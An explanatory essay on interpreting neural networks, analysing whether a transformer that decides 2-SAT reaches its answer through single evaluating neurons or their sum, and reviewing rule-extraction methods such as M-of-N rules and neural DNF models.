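Neural networks can handle larger logic problems, but they need other methods. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) uses a related problem with 25 variables and 15 clauses of three literals, in which exactly one literal in each clause must be true. The training examples show a solver guessing the value of a random variable and then applying logical rules to deduce what follows. The trained transformer found a correct assignment for 99.10% of the formulas. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026)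 describes a network that represents a formula as a graph, with links between each clause and its variables. Its parameters don't depend on the number of variables, so the same network can run on formulas of any size, and the tests include some with 400 variables. A layer with one neuron for each assignment would need more than 10¹²⁰ neurons for 400 variables.

Both of these networks have to produce a satisfying assignment, and their formulas always have one. The 2-SAT transformer only has to output whether one exists, so it can add up the results of its checks without tracking which check succeeded.

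## Does one neuron settle the answer in that model, or do several share the work?

Probably one neuron settles the answer for some formulas and several settle it together for others. One strongly active evaluating neuron is enough to make the network answer SAT, but the activations Palumbo and colleagues report are often too low to guarantee this. They do not report how often a single neuron is enough in practice.

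### How far one neuron gets

One evaluating neuron guarantees the answer SAT if its activation reaches about 2.07, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that individual neurons do not consistently reach 2. For example, neuron 10's activation averages about 1.5 on formulas that the assignment TFFFF satisfies. With a coefficient of 2.9, that contributes 4.35. Attention can subtract up to 6, so other neurons have to supply the remaining 1.65 to offset it fully. A second neuron could do this with an activation of 0.57.

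If the activations were weaker, it would take more neurons to reach 6. Palumbo and colleagues count activations above 0.5 as true when translating them into true and false. A neuron at 0.5 contributes only 1.45, so four would total 5.8 and five would total 7.25.

These figures are worst cases. The activation a lone neuron needs falls quickly when attention subtracts less than 6 or the neuron's coefficient is above 2.9, as illustrative values show.

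| Attention subtracts | Activation needed with a coefficient of 2.9 | Activation needed with a coefficient of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.07 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Even with the smallest coefficient, an activation of 1.5 is enough to decide a formula by itself whenever attention subtracts less than 4.35. Neuron 10 might therefore decide many formulas alone, although its average activation is below 2.07.

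The average also doesn't show how often neuron 10 exceeds 2.07. The neuron could have an activation of 1.5 on every formula that TFFFF satisfies and never reach 2.07, or it could have an activation of 3 on half of them and 0 on the rest, and exceed 2.07 half the time.

Because ReLU activations can't be negative, an average of 1.5 means neuron 10 can reach 2.07 on at most 1.5 ÷ 2.07, or about 72%, of these formulas. On at least 27% of them, its activation is below the level that guarantees a SAT answer. If the network still answers SAT on one of those, either that formula required less activation from neuron 10 than the worst case does, or other neurons contributed.

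The same reasoning applies to the other assignments. Palumbo and colleagues found that every assignment has a neuron that raises the SAT logit by at least 2.9 on average across the formulas the assignment satisfies. If the best neuron for an assignment averaged only 2.9, its contribution could reach 6 on no more than 48% of those formulas.

Some neurons can contribute far more than these averages. Palumbo and colleagues plot each neuron's largest effect on the SAT logit on a scale that runs to 25, which suggests that at least one neuron can contribute several times the 6 needed. But the smallest winning logit in their data was only slightly above 0. On that formula, the neurons' total contribution almost exactly equalled the amount that attention subtracted, so a small change in one active neuron could have reversed the answer.

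Palumbo and colleagues suggest, based on neuron 10 and the overlap between neurons, that "moderate activation may be necessary across several neurons" for the network to answer SAT in some cases, and that this may explain the redundancy. The arithmetic is consistent with both possibilities, as is an experiment in which they replaced the activations with on-off values and found that 0.5 was too low a value for "on". None of this shows how many formulas need more than one neuron.

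### Counting the overlap

Palumbo and colleagues list the assignments that each evaluating neuron responds to. A neuron counts as responding to an assignment if its activation averages more than 0.5 on the formulas that the assignment satisfies. The paper doesn't give a total, but counting the entries gives 57 pairs of a neuron and an assignment. If each of the 34 neurons responded to only one assignment, there would be 34 pairs, two more than needed to cover all 32 assignments.

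The last column of this table gives the activation each listed neuron would need if they all contributed equally and no other neuron contributed. The values are for the worst case, rounded up.

| Neurons listed for an assignment | Number of assignments | Activation each neuron would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 (FTTTT) | 0.52 |

Only half of the assignments have any overlap, which fits poorly with the idea that several listed neurons always contribute to the answer. If overlap makes up for moderate activations, neurons that are alone on their assignments should be more strongly active than the others. Comparing the two groups' average activations would be an easy way to check this.

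But an assignment with one listed neuron may also depend on others, because the list leaves out neurons below the cut-off. A neuron that averages 0.4 misses the cut-off but still contributes at least 1.16 on average, and it may contribute much more on particular formulas.

It may also include overlap that isn't real, because many formulas have several satisfying assignments. Suppose each formula has ten random clauses, each joining two different variables. TFFFT makes 30 of the 40 possible clauses true, and TFFFF, which differs only in the last variable, makes 26 of those 30 true. So if TFFFT satisfies a formula, the probability that TFFFF does too is (26/30)¹⁰, or about 24%.

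A neuron that tested only TFFFF, with an activation of 3 if TFFFF satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, would average 0.24 × 3, or 0.72, on formulas that TFFFT satisfies. That is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the list would include TFFFT for this neuron. It would also include the other four assignments that differ from TFFFF in one variable, although the neuron tests none of these five.

Most of the 34 evaluating neurons probably don't reach the guaranteed level of 2.1 reliably for any assignment. On random formulas, a neuron that reached 2.1 every time a certain assignment was satisfying would have at least six entries in the published list, one for that assignment and five for its nearest neighbours. The list has only 57 entries, so at most nine neurons could fit this description.

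Palumbo and colleagues have more direct evidence that the neurons are unreliable. Each neuron they list for an assignment has a high average activation on the formulas that the assignment satisfies. For every such neuron, they found a formula that the assignment satisfies but on which the neuron's activation was too low. Some of these failures must be harmless, since the network is right on nearly all test formulas. A formula may have a second satisfying assignment that activates a different neuron, or another neuron listed for the same assignment may activate. But if a formula has only one satisfying assignment, and the only neuron listed for it fails, a correct answer has to come from neurons that the list doesn't connect with that assignment.

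### What the combined averages hide

For each of the 32 assignments, Palumbo and colleagues also added up the contributions of all 34 evaluating neurons and averaged the total over the formulas that the assignment satisfies. Every average was large enough for the network to answer SAT. This is good evidence that the network accounts for every assignment, which a single neuron's average couldn't show.

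The mean total is weaker evidence of how much each neuron contributes. If three neurons contribute 12, 0 and 0, the first alone is enough to meet a threshold of 6. If they contribute 4 each, the total is still 12, but meeting that threshold takes two of them. Averaging also hides differences between formulas, since a mean of 12 could include some formulas with totals of 20 and others that barely pass.

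The average total over all satisfiable formulas is well below the lowest of the 32 averages for individual assignments, even though every satisfiable formula belongs to at least one of those groups. Palumbo and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, since each neuron has a large effect on only some of the satisfiable formulas. The overlap between groups also matters, because a formula with several satisfying assignments counts once in the overall average but several times among the 32.

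Three invented formulas reproduce the effect. Only assignment A satisfies the first, only assignment B satisfies the second, and both satisfy the third.

| Formula | Satisfying assignments | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 |
| 2 | B | 8 |
| 3 | A and B | 16 |

The average over the three formulas is 10.7. The average for A, which covers formulas 1 and 3, is 12, and the average for B is also 12. Both are higher than the overall average because they include formula 3, which has the largest total.

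The 32 averages can all be above the overall figure only if formulas with more satisfying assignments tend to get larger totals, which implies that the network usually has more evidence for SAT when a formula can be satisfied in more ways. If the number of satisfying assignments were unrelated to the total, the mean of the 32 averages, weighted by group size, would equal the overall figure.

The averages for individual assignments therefore give extra weight, probably a lot, to easy formulas. If TFFFF satisfies a random formula of the kind described above, an average of 2.3 other assignments satisfy it too. The hardest formulas for the network are probably those with exactly one satisfying assignment, because fewer neurons should respond to them. Each of these formulas counts in only one of the 32 averages, alongside many formulas with more satisfying assignments.

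Neuron 10's average of 1.5 has the same problem. Some of the formulas included in it have other satisfying assignments that also affect neuron 10, and in this network an extra satisfying assignment can raise or lower a neuron's activation. We can't tell from the average how strongly neuron 10 responds when TFFFF is the only satisfying assignment.

### The missing measurement

The most useful missing figure is the share of satisfiable formulas on which the largest single neuron's contribution exceeds the threshold. It would measure how often one neuron is enough, using each formula's actual threshold and each neuron's actual coefficient instead of the worst cases.

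The pseudocode that Palumbo and colleagues publish contains most of what the measurement needs. One function reads the activations of the evaluating neurons and compares each with 0.5. Another piece of code takes the output of the second block's attention and averages it over the training formulas. The measurement would keep the activations as numbers and use the attention output for each formula separately:

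1. Run the network on satisfiable test formulas and keep those that it correctly classifies as SAT.
2. For each formula, record the 34 activations at the last position, along with the attention output that travels around the MLP layer.
3. Multiply each activation by its output coefficient to get the neuron's contribution.
4. Use the unembedding to calculate how much the attention output changes the SAT logit, and add the effect of any constant in the MLP layer's output. The threshold is this number with its sign reversed.
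5. Check whether the largest contribution is above the threshold.

As a test of the calculation, the 34 contributions minus the threshold should add up to almost exactly the network's own SAT logit.

One could also use the same data to find how many neurons each formula needs, by adding the contributions from largest to smallest until the total passes the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 5 and the contributions are 3.5, 2 and 0.5, the formula needs two neurons, because the first contributes only 3.5 and the first two add up to 5.5.

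If nearly all satisfiable formulas needed only one neuron, the last step would be an OR in practice, and the overlap would mostly be redundant. If a large share needed two or more, the network would rely on the sum, and an OR would not describe how it reaches many of its answers.

It would help to report results separately for formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment, which a program can identify by trying all 32 assignments. When a formula has several satisfying assignments, two neurons may contribute because each tests a different one, so they can share the work without overlapping. If the network still needs two neurons when only one assignment works, both are responding to a formula with the same single solution, which is much closer to the redundancy that Palumbo and colleagues had in mind.

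## What is lost when graded activations are turned into true or false?

Turning activations into true or false discards the difference between a neuron that could determine the answer alone and one that could do so only in combination with others. An evaluating neuron with an activation of 0.6 and one with an activation of 3 both become true. In the 2-SAT network, a true-or-false description still gives almost the same answers as the network, though this depends partly on how the truth values are converted back into numbers. Palumbo and colleagues turn every "true" into an activation of 2, which individual neurons often don't reach.

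### Translating in both directions

Comparing a discrete interpretation with a network requires a translation in each direction. An abstraction function turns activations into truth values. For the 2-SAT network, an evaluating neuron is true if its activation is above 0.5 and false otherwise. A concretization function turns truth values back into activations, with true becoming 2 and false becoming 0.

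The approach is inspired by abstract interpretation, which analyses computer programs without tracking exact values. For example, an analysis that tracks only signs can show that the product of two negative numbers is positive, but it can't determine the sign of −3 + 5, because that depends on the sizes of the numbers. The last step of the 2-SAT network is also a sum, so we should expect a similar difficulty there.

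The next table takes a neuron with an output coefficient of 2.9 through both translations.

| Activation | Truth value | Activation after translating back | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | false | 0 | 1.16 | 0 |
| 0.6 | true | 2 | 1.74 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | true | 2 | 4.35 | 5.8 |
| 3 | true | 2 | 8.7 | 5.8 |

Turning activations into true or false removes weak responses, increases moderate ones and reduces strong ones. The first two rows differ by 0.58 before the translation and by 5.8 after it, nearly enough to offset the most that attention can subtract.

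### The four axioms

Palumbo and colleagues give four axioms that a description must meet. They split the network and the description into matching steps. In the 2-SAT network, the first step is the parser, the second produces the activations of the evaluating neurons, and the third produces the answer.

To state the axioms, let Nᵢ(x) be the network's values after step i on a formula x, and let N(x) be its final answer. Let Dᵢ(x) be the description's result after step i, working from the formula alone, and let dᵢ be the description's version of step i by itself. Let αᵢ and γᵢ be the abstraction and concretization functions for the values after step i, and let Rᵢ be the part of the network after step i.

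Each axiom says that an equation holds with probability at least 1 − ε for a randomly chosen formula.

| Axiom | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = Dᵢ(x) | The description, run from the start, reaches the same truth values as the network. |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = dᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))) | One step of the description gives the right result when it starts from the network's own previous values. |
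| Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(Dᵢ(x))) = N(x) | The description can replace everything up to step i without changing the network's answer. |
| Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(dᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))))) = N(x) | The description can replace step i alone without changing the network's answer. |

Suppose TFFFF satisfies a formula and neuron 10 has an activation of 1.5, which the abstraction function maps to true. This agrees with a description in which neuron 10 is true whenever TFFFF satisfies the formula. To test replaceability, the experimenter sets neuron 10's activation to 2, sets the other evaluating neurons in the same way, and runs the rest of the network to see if its answer changes.

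The component axioms help to locate errors. If every step of the description is right on an input when it starts from the network's own values, the description is also right on that input when run from the start. The prefix error after any step is therefore at most the sum of the component errors up to that step. For example, if a parser description is wrong on 1% of formulas and a neuron description is wrong on 3%, together they are wrong about the neurons on at most 4%.

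A description could predict every neuron's truth value correctly and still fail as a replacement for the neurons, because the numbers put back into the network could be small enough to change its answers. A description could also be wrong about several neurons without changing the answer.

### What ε measures

The reported ε is an upper confidence bound on the error rate, so it is higher than the share of errors in the sample. At 95% confidence, for instance, it is the error rate at which a sample would have so few errors only 5% of the time.

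If a description makes no errors on 1,000 formulas, solving (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on its error rate of about 0.003. A larger sample brings the bound closer to the observed rate. With 24 errors in 10,000 formulas, the observed rate is 0.0024 and the bound is about 0.0034. With 240 errors in 100,000, the observed rate is the same but the bound falls to about 0.0027.

The bound applies only to formulas drawn in the same way as the sample, so a description with a low ε could still fail badly on an unusual kind of formula.

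### Plain ORs and decision trees

Palumbo and colleagues test two descriptions of the evaluating neurons. In the first, each neuron is a plain OR of assignments, so it is true if at least one assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The 57 entries on these lists show the overlap between neurons.

In the second, each neuron is a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks on assignments. Unlike a plain OR, a tree can contain NOT. For example, an invented tree for "TFFFF satisfies the formula AND NOT TTFFF satisfies the formula" might first check TFFFF and output false if it doesn't satisfy the formula. If it does, the tree would check TTFFF and output true only if TTFFF doesn't satisfy the formula.

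A ReLU neuron could easily behave like this. The clause (NOT x₂ OR x₃) is true under TFFFF but false under TTFFF. If clauses of this kind raise a neuron's weighted sum, the neuron will be more active when the formula rules out TTFFF. A plain OR can't express this, because adding a satisfying assignment never changes its output from true to false.

The trees describe the neurons better but the answers worse.

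| Description | ε for the hidden layer | ε for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ORs | 0.309 | 0.0029 |
| Decision trees | 0.182 | 0.0128 |

The hidden-layer figures look poor under a strict test. The equivalence axioms compare whole lists of truth values, so one wrong neuron out of 34 is enough to make a formula count as an error. If no two neurons were wrong on the same formula, each could be wrong on only 0.9% of formulas and the error rate could still be 0.309.

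Half of the formulas are unsatisfiable, and these are easy for both the plain ORs and the trees. No assignment satisfies them, so every plain OR is false, and the network's own neurons are mostly close to zero. Most of the errors are therefore probably on satisfiable formulas. If nearly all of them are, the plain ORs get at least one neuron wrong on about 60% of satisfiable formulas, and the trees on about 36%.

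### Why the answers can be right when the neurons are wrong

The description's last step is an OR, so many errors in its inputs don't change the result. If one neuron is correctly true, the result is true even if the description is wrong about the others. An error changes the result only if it removes the last true value or adds one when every value should be false.

Here are three invented satisfiable formulas in a network with three neurons, where T is true and F is false.

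| Formula | Network's neurons | Plain ORs | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, F, F | T, T, F | T, F, F |
| 2 | F, T, F | T, T, F | F, T, F |
| 3 | F, F, T | F, F, T | F, F, F |

The plain ORs are wrong about the neurons for two of the three formulas, but each list contains a true value, so all three answers are "satisfiable". The trees are wrong only once, but that error removes the only true value and changes the answer.

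The published trees can produce this kind of error because none of them has TFTFF or TTTFT as a positive condition, meaning an assignment that can make a neuron true when it satisfies the formula. If one of these two is the only assignment that satisfies a formula, every tree is false and the description wrongly classifies the formula as unsatisfiable. The plain ORs cover all 32 assignments.

The following ten clauses make up a formula that only TFTFF satisfies:

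- (x₁ OR x₂) and (x₁ OR NOT x₂) together force x₁ to be true.
- (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂), (NOT x₁ OR x₃), (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₄) and (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₅) then make x₃ true and the other three variables false.
- (x₃ OR x₄), (x₃ OR x₅), (NOT x₂ OR NOT x₄) and (NOT x₄ OR NOT x₅) are all true under that assignment.

The plain ORs correctly classify this formula as satisfiable, but the trees do not. A solver such as Z3 can look for such cases without testing formulas one at a time. The search would be for a set of clauses that some assignment satisfies but that leaves every tree false.

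These two omissions could account for most or all of the difference in final error, about one formula in a hundred. In random formulas with exactly one solution, each of the 32 assignments is equally likely to be that solution, so 2 in 32 of these formulas should have TFTFF or TTTFT as their solution. Half of all formulas are satisfiable, so for the omissions to explain the whole difference, about 32% of satisfiable formulas would need to have exactly one solution. For random formulas of the kind described earlier, the share is between about 20% and 40%. The NOT conditions may add a few more errors by making a neuron false when it was the only one that the description could have made true.

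The plain ORs have low error for a different reason. Because their lists cover all 32 assignments, at least one neuron is true exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The description therefore solves 2-SAT perfectly and disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. The network is wrong on 0.24% of test formulas, and 0.0029 is just above that rate, as we would expect from an upper confidence bound.

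Any correct method of solving 2-SAT, such as following implications, would do equally well on this measure. The hidden-layer comparison is more informative about how the network reaches its answer, and the trees do better on that comparison.

### Raising "true" to 2

Whether neurons can be replaced depends on the number used to represent true. Palumbo and colleagues also tried 0.5, the cut-off above which a neuron counts as true. With that value, the network's answer changed on up to 24.9% of formulas for the trees and up to 13.5% for the plain ORs.

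These percentages understate the effect on satisfiable formulas. The evaluating neurons all have positive output coefficients, so lowering their activations can only lower the SAT logit, which can change an answer from SAT to UNSAT but never the reverse. About half of the formulas are satisfiable, so the network's answer changes to UNSAT on about half of the satisfiable formulas with the trees and on about a quarter of them with the plain ORs.

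Once every true neuron has the same activation, the network's last step is close to counting the true neurons, and the chosen activation determines how many are needed. The table shows this number for neurons with a coefficient of 2.9. It includes an activation of 1.5 because that is neuron 10's average on formulas that TFFFF satisfies.

| Attention subtracts | True neurons needed if true = 0.5 | If true = 1.5 | If true = 2 |
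|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a value of 2, one true neuron is enough in every row, so the last step is an OR. With a value of 0.5, the network often needs several true neurons. This probably explains why the trees lose more answers than the plain ORs. The trees' NOT conditions make some neurons false that a plain OR would make true, which leaves fewer contributions to add up.

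Palumbo and colleagues chose 2 as the value for "true" because that is roughly the activation at which any one evaluating neuron can make the output SAT. In the description, one satisfying assignment is enough, so the number that replaces "true" must be large enough for one neuron to produce that output. Using 0.5 for every neuron would make nearly all of them weaker than they really are, because 0.5 is only the threshold for counting as true. Neuron 10, for example, must average at least 1.5 over the cases where it counts as true.

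The objection is that assigning a value of 2 to every true neuron builds the OR into the test. In the earlier example, three neurons with activations of 0.7 and coefficients of 2.9 together only just pass a threshold of 6. After translation, all three count as true and each contributes 5.8, so any two would be enough, or just one if the threshold were 5. The answer is still SAT, so the description passes the test even though the original network needed all three neurons.

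A description can still fail this test. When a single neuron has an activation of 0.7 and attention subtracts 4, the network outputs UNSAT. If the description sets the neuron to true, its contribution rises from 2.03 to 5.8 and the output changes to SAT. A low error therefore shows that such cases are rare and that the description is true for the right formulas. It can't show whether one neuron or several produced the original output.

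*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies networks in which most weights are zero, makes a general form of this objection. It argues that to understand a feature fully, one must explain when it activates and either explain how strongly it activates or claim that the strength doesn't matter. Turning every true value into 2 amounts to claiming that the strength doesn't matter, and the results with 0.5 show that this claim fails for at least some strengths. The paper's method also offers a better choice of number.

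The same paper replaces each component's value with one of two numbers, depending on whether the value is above or below a threshold. These numbers start as the component's average values above and below it. The paper tries thresholds a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way between the lowest and highest values observed. It then trains the model while gradually making the switch between the two numbers more abrupt, and measures how well the model still performs its task.

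Applying this to the 2-SAT network without retraining would give each neuron its own value for true, equal to its average activation over the cases where it exceeds 0.5. The total contribution would stay close to its usual size. If the answers hardly changed, we could conclude that differences in strength between formulas seldom matter. Repeating the test with several values for true between 0.5 and 2 would also help. If the errors disappeared at 0.8, the choice of 2 would matter much less than if they persisted up to 1.9.

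I would accept 2 as a simplification for showing that an OR could do the neurons' job. It isn't suitable for showing that the network's own sum works as an OR, because it makes weak neurons as strong as they would need to be for that to be true.

### Networks trained to use on-off values

The 2-SAT network learned with graded activations, and the researchers converted them to true or false after training. A network trained with on-off values can adjust the weights in its later layers to suit them, so it may lose much less.

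*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) tests this with layers that expand an input into many more units and keep only the most active ones. Recording only which units were active, not how strongly, lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points at every layer width. Ordinary ReLU layers, in which many units can be active at once, lost slightly more when they were wide, with a median loss of 0.43 points for layers 128 times as wide as the input. When the task was to predict a quantity instead of a category, on-off values made every type of layer less accurate.

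For classification, then, the pattern of active units can carry almost all of the useful information if the network has learned to rely on it. We can't conclude from the small losses that a network trained with graded activations already works this way.

Researchers have also tried on-off values in sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a list of features, few of which are active at once. These features are easier to interpret than individual neurons, but often only when they are strongly active. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced every feature to be exactly 0 or 1. This made the features easier to interpret, because small differences in strength could no longer carry information, but the autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately.

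The change also produced more features that were active on a very large share of inputs and had no clear meaning. After Quirke and colleagues adjusted the scores for how often features were active, the graded versions did slightly better.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in reconstruction error between its on-off autoencoder and the methods it was compared with. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the design and isn't inevitable when only two values are used. An autoencoder can make up for the lost information about activation strength by using more features, such as one for "some links" and another for "many links". The 34 evaluating neurons have no such extra features, because each has only one truth value to represent all activations of 0.5 or more.

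## What kind of logical rule can describe such a layer?

A counting rule, such as "at least 5 of 34", can describe the layer exactly in one line if its neurons are either on or off and contribute equal amounts. An OR of ANDs is exact for any layer of on-off neurons, but it can have hundreds of thousands of terms. A plain OR is short, but it is wrong whenever the decision requires several neurons together. With graded activations, all three can be wrong because the same neuron may be enough alone on one input and not on another.

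### One line or 278,256 terms

If each true neuron in the 2-SAT network contributed only 1.45, at least five would have to be true for the network to answer SAT when attention subtracts nearly 6. A plain OR of the 34 neurons would then be wrong whenever one to four of them were true.

An OR of ANDs, also known as disjunctive normal form (DNF), corrects this by listing every group of neurons that is enough. Any five of the 34 neurons are enough, so the list has 278,256 terms, one for each possible group of five.

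No exact OR of ANDs is shorter. When exactly five neurons are true, some term must be true, and that term must require all five. If it left one out, it would stay true when that neuron switched off, and the rule would output yes with only four true neurons. Each group of five therefore needs its own term.

An AND of ORs does a little better, but it is still too long for anyone to read. Fewer than five neurons are true exactly when some group of 30 is entirely false, so the rule only has to require at least one true neuron in each of the 46,376 possible groups of 30.

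The counting rule is much shorter, but it holds only if the threshold is fixed and the contributions are equal. The 2-SAT network's threshold varies between formulas, so no single counting rule would cover all the formulas.

The coefficients also differ. Suppose true neurons have an activation of 1.5, attention subtracts 6, four neurons have a coefficient of 4.2 and the other thirty have 2.9. Each of the four contributes 6.3, which exceeds 6 on its own, while each of the thirty contributes 4.35, so it takes two of them to exceed 6. The rule becomes "at least one of these four, or at least two of those thirty", which still fits on one line but has 439 terms when written as an OR of ANDs.

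### Counting rules in the 1990s

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) introduced a method for extracting such rules, which they called M-of-N rules. Their networks recognised features of DNA, including promoters, which are short sequences that start the expression of a gene. Like most researchers extracting rules at the time, they assumed that every neuron's activation is close to either 0 or 1.

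Earlier methods searched for every set of inputs whose weights exceed a neuron's threshold and wrote one rule for each set. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the resulting rules were fragments of a single counting rule. In one of their examples, four separate rules amount to "3 of B, C, D and NOT E". Their own method works on groups of inputs instead:

1. Group the inputs that have similar weights, and give every member of a group the group's average weight.
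2. Delete groups that make no difference to whether the neuron is active.
3. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
4. Write each neuron as a rule that counts the true inputs in each group, and simplify the rule if possible.

They illustrate the simplification with a neuron that is true when 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D and E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y and Z) exceeds 10. Three rules cover every case:

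- at least two of B, C, D and E (10.2 or more)
- at least one of B, C, D and E, and at least two of X, Y and Z (12.1 or more)
- all of X, Y and Z (10.5)

The same neuron needs 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 terms when written as an OR of ANDs. Towell and Shavlik kept the weighted sum when simplifying it would have produced more than five rules.

For the promoter networks, the older method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total, and these rules matched the networks' answers on 87% of the training examples. The counting rules matched on 99%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method because Towell and Shavlik had to limit how many rules it could find, and more rules would have matched the networks better. But a larger set would have been even harder to understand.

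When a promoter network got a training example wrong, the counting rules gave the same wrong answer only 10% of the time. The rules therefore described the task better than they described the network's mistakes.

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) remarks that researchers had since forgotten M-of-N rules, and applies them to image classifiers. The activations in those networks take a range of values, so the method has to choose a cut-off for each neuron before counting.

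### Networks built from soft ANDs and ORs

Another approach is to design the network so that its weights translate easily into rules. In a neural DNF model, one layer of nodes behaves roughly like ANDs and the next roughly like ORs. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) shows why the translation often goes wrong and how to correct much of the error.

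The inputs to a node range from −1 for false to 1 for true, with intermediate values for degrees of belief. The node's output is

tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β), where β = δ × (max|w| − sum|w|).

Here max|w| is the largest absolute weight and sum|w| is the sum of the absolute weights. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1 without changing its sign, so the node counts as true when the expression in brackets is above zero. The node behaves like an AND when δ is 1 and like an OR when δ is −1.

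Take an OR-like node with positive weights, and let every input be exactly −1 or 1. Let M be the largest weight, S the sum of the weights, and t the sum of the weights whose inputs are true. The true inputs add t, the false inputs subtract S − t, and β is S − M. The total is

t − (S − t) + (S − M) = 2t − M,

so the node is true when t exceeds M/2. One true input forces a yes only if its weight is more than half the largest weight. Inputs with smaller weights have to combine. With weights of 6, 2 and 2, for instance, the cut-off is 3, so the first input is enough alone and the other two are enough together.

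The input with the largest weight can always make such a node output yes, because its weight, M, is greater than the threshold, M/2. This is not guaranteed in an ordinary layer, where training can set the threshold higher than any single input's contribution.

For an AND-like node, the same algebra gives M − 2f, where f is the total weight of the conditions that fail. Each condition requires an input to be true if its weight is positive and false if its weight is negative. The node is true when f is less than M/2, so it can still be true when a few unimportant conditions fail.

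### One node, three rules

Baugh and colleagues give the example of an AND-like node with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 for the inputs a₁ to a₅. Half the largest absolute weight is 3, so the node is false if a₁ or a₅ is true, because a condition with weight 6 then fails. If both are false, the result depends on the three conditions with weight 2: a₂ false, a₃ false and a₄ true.

| Conditions of weight 2 that fail | Sum before tanh | Output | Node counts as |
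|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.000 | true |
| 1 | 2 | 0.964 | true |
| 2 | −2 | −0.964 | false |
| 3 | −6 | −1.000 | false |

The usual way to translate a node is to delete all weights up to a certain size, set the rest to 6 or −6, and read the result as a single AND. Here this can produce two rules, and neither matches the node, which is true for four of the 32 input combinations. Keeping all five weights gives a rule that requires all five conditions and is true for only one combination. Deleting the weights of size 2 gives a rule that requires only that a₁ and a₅ are false, which is true for eight.

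Baugh and colleagues call a node like this entangled, because no single AND has the same behaviour. Three rules together reproduce it exactly:

- a₁, a₃ and a₅ are false and a₄ is true.
- a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₅ are false.
- a₁, a₂ and a₅ are false and a₄ is true.

Each rule leaves out one of the conditions with weight 2. A counting rule would be shorter. It would require a₁ and a₅ to be false and at least two of the other three conditions to hold.

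### How much splitting recovers

To split a node automatically, the method looks for groups of conditions whose weights add up to less than half the largest weight. The node can be true even if all the conditions in such a group fail. For each group that can't take another condition without reaching this limit, the method writes one AND that requires every condition outside the group. Together, the ANDs match the original node when every input is exactly −1 or 1.

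Baugh and colleagues measured how much the F1 score fell when they translated trained models into rules. This score combines the share of the model's yes answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Loss with deleted weights | Loss with split nodes | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk (artificial puzzle) | 0.076 | 0.008 | 89% |
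| Breast cancer | 0.050 | 0.003 | 94% |
| Mushroom | 0.316 | 0.029 | 91% |
| Diabetes | 0.031 | 0.021 | 32% |
| Car | 0.122 | 0.027 | 78% |
| Covertype | 0.036 | 0.043 | none |
| Flower genes | 0.085 | 0.007 | 92% |
| Budding yeast | 0.159 | 0.007 | 96% |
| Fission yeast | 0.141 | 0.013 | 91% |
| Mammalian cell cycle | 0.045 | 0.005 | 89% |

Splitting recovers roughly nine tenths of the loss on seven of the ten datasets, although the breast cancer figures are too noisy to support much of a conclusion. On Covertype, splitting does slightly worse than deleting weights. The AND nodes for that dataset take their inputs from another neural network, which may not output exactly −1 or 1, so the guarantee no longer applies. Baugh and colleagues suggest this and the difficulty of the task as possible reasons for the worse result.

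The extracted rules have no way to count, so a single threshold can take several rules to express. For one gene in fission yeast, the program contains five rules with four conditions each, which together mean "at least four of these five conditions hold". Finding the rules can also be slow, because the search time grows exponentially with the number of inputs a node uses.

Baugh and colleagues split only the AND nodes. They still delete small weights from the OR nodes, because those nodes take their inputs from the AND layer, whose outputs may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Splitting the OR nodes gave worse results in their experiments.

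In one of their examples, rounding changes an OR node's output. The node has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 for two AND nodes, so β is 1.28. On a certain input, the AND nodes output −0.52 and 0.54. The sum is −1.78 + 0.69 + 1.28 = 0.19, so the OR node is true. Rounding the AND nodes' outputs to −1 and 1 changes the sum to −3.43 + 1.28 + 1.28 = −0.87, so the OR node becomes false.

With inputs of exactly −1 or 1, the second AND node could never force a yes, because 1.28 is less than half of 3.43. It does so here only because the first AND node is weakly false. The evaluating neurons in the 2-SAT network have the same problem.

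### Explaining one answer at a time

A minimal sufficient set of neurons can explain a single answer without a rule for the whole layer. The activations of these neurons guarantee the answer whatever the other neurons' activations are, and the guarantee fails if any of them is removed from the set. If all the output coefficients are positive, a set is sufficient for a yes when, for that input, its contributions add up to more than the threshold.

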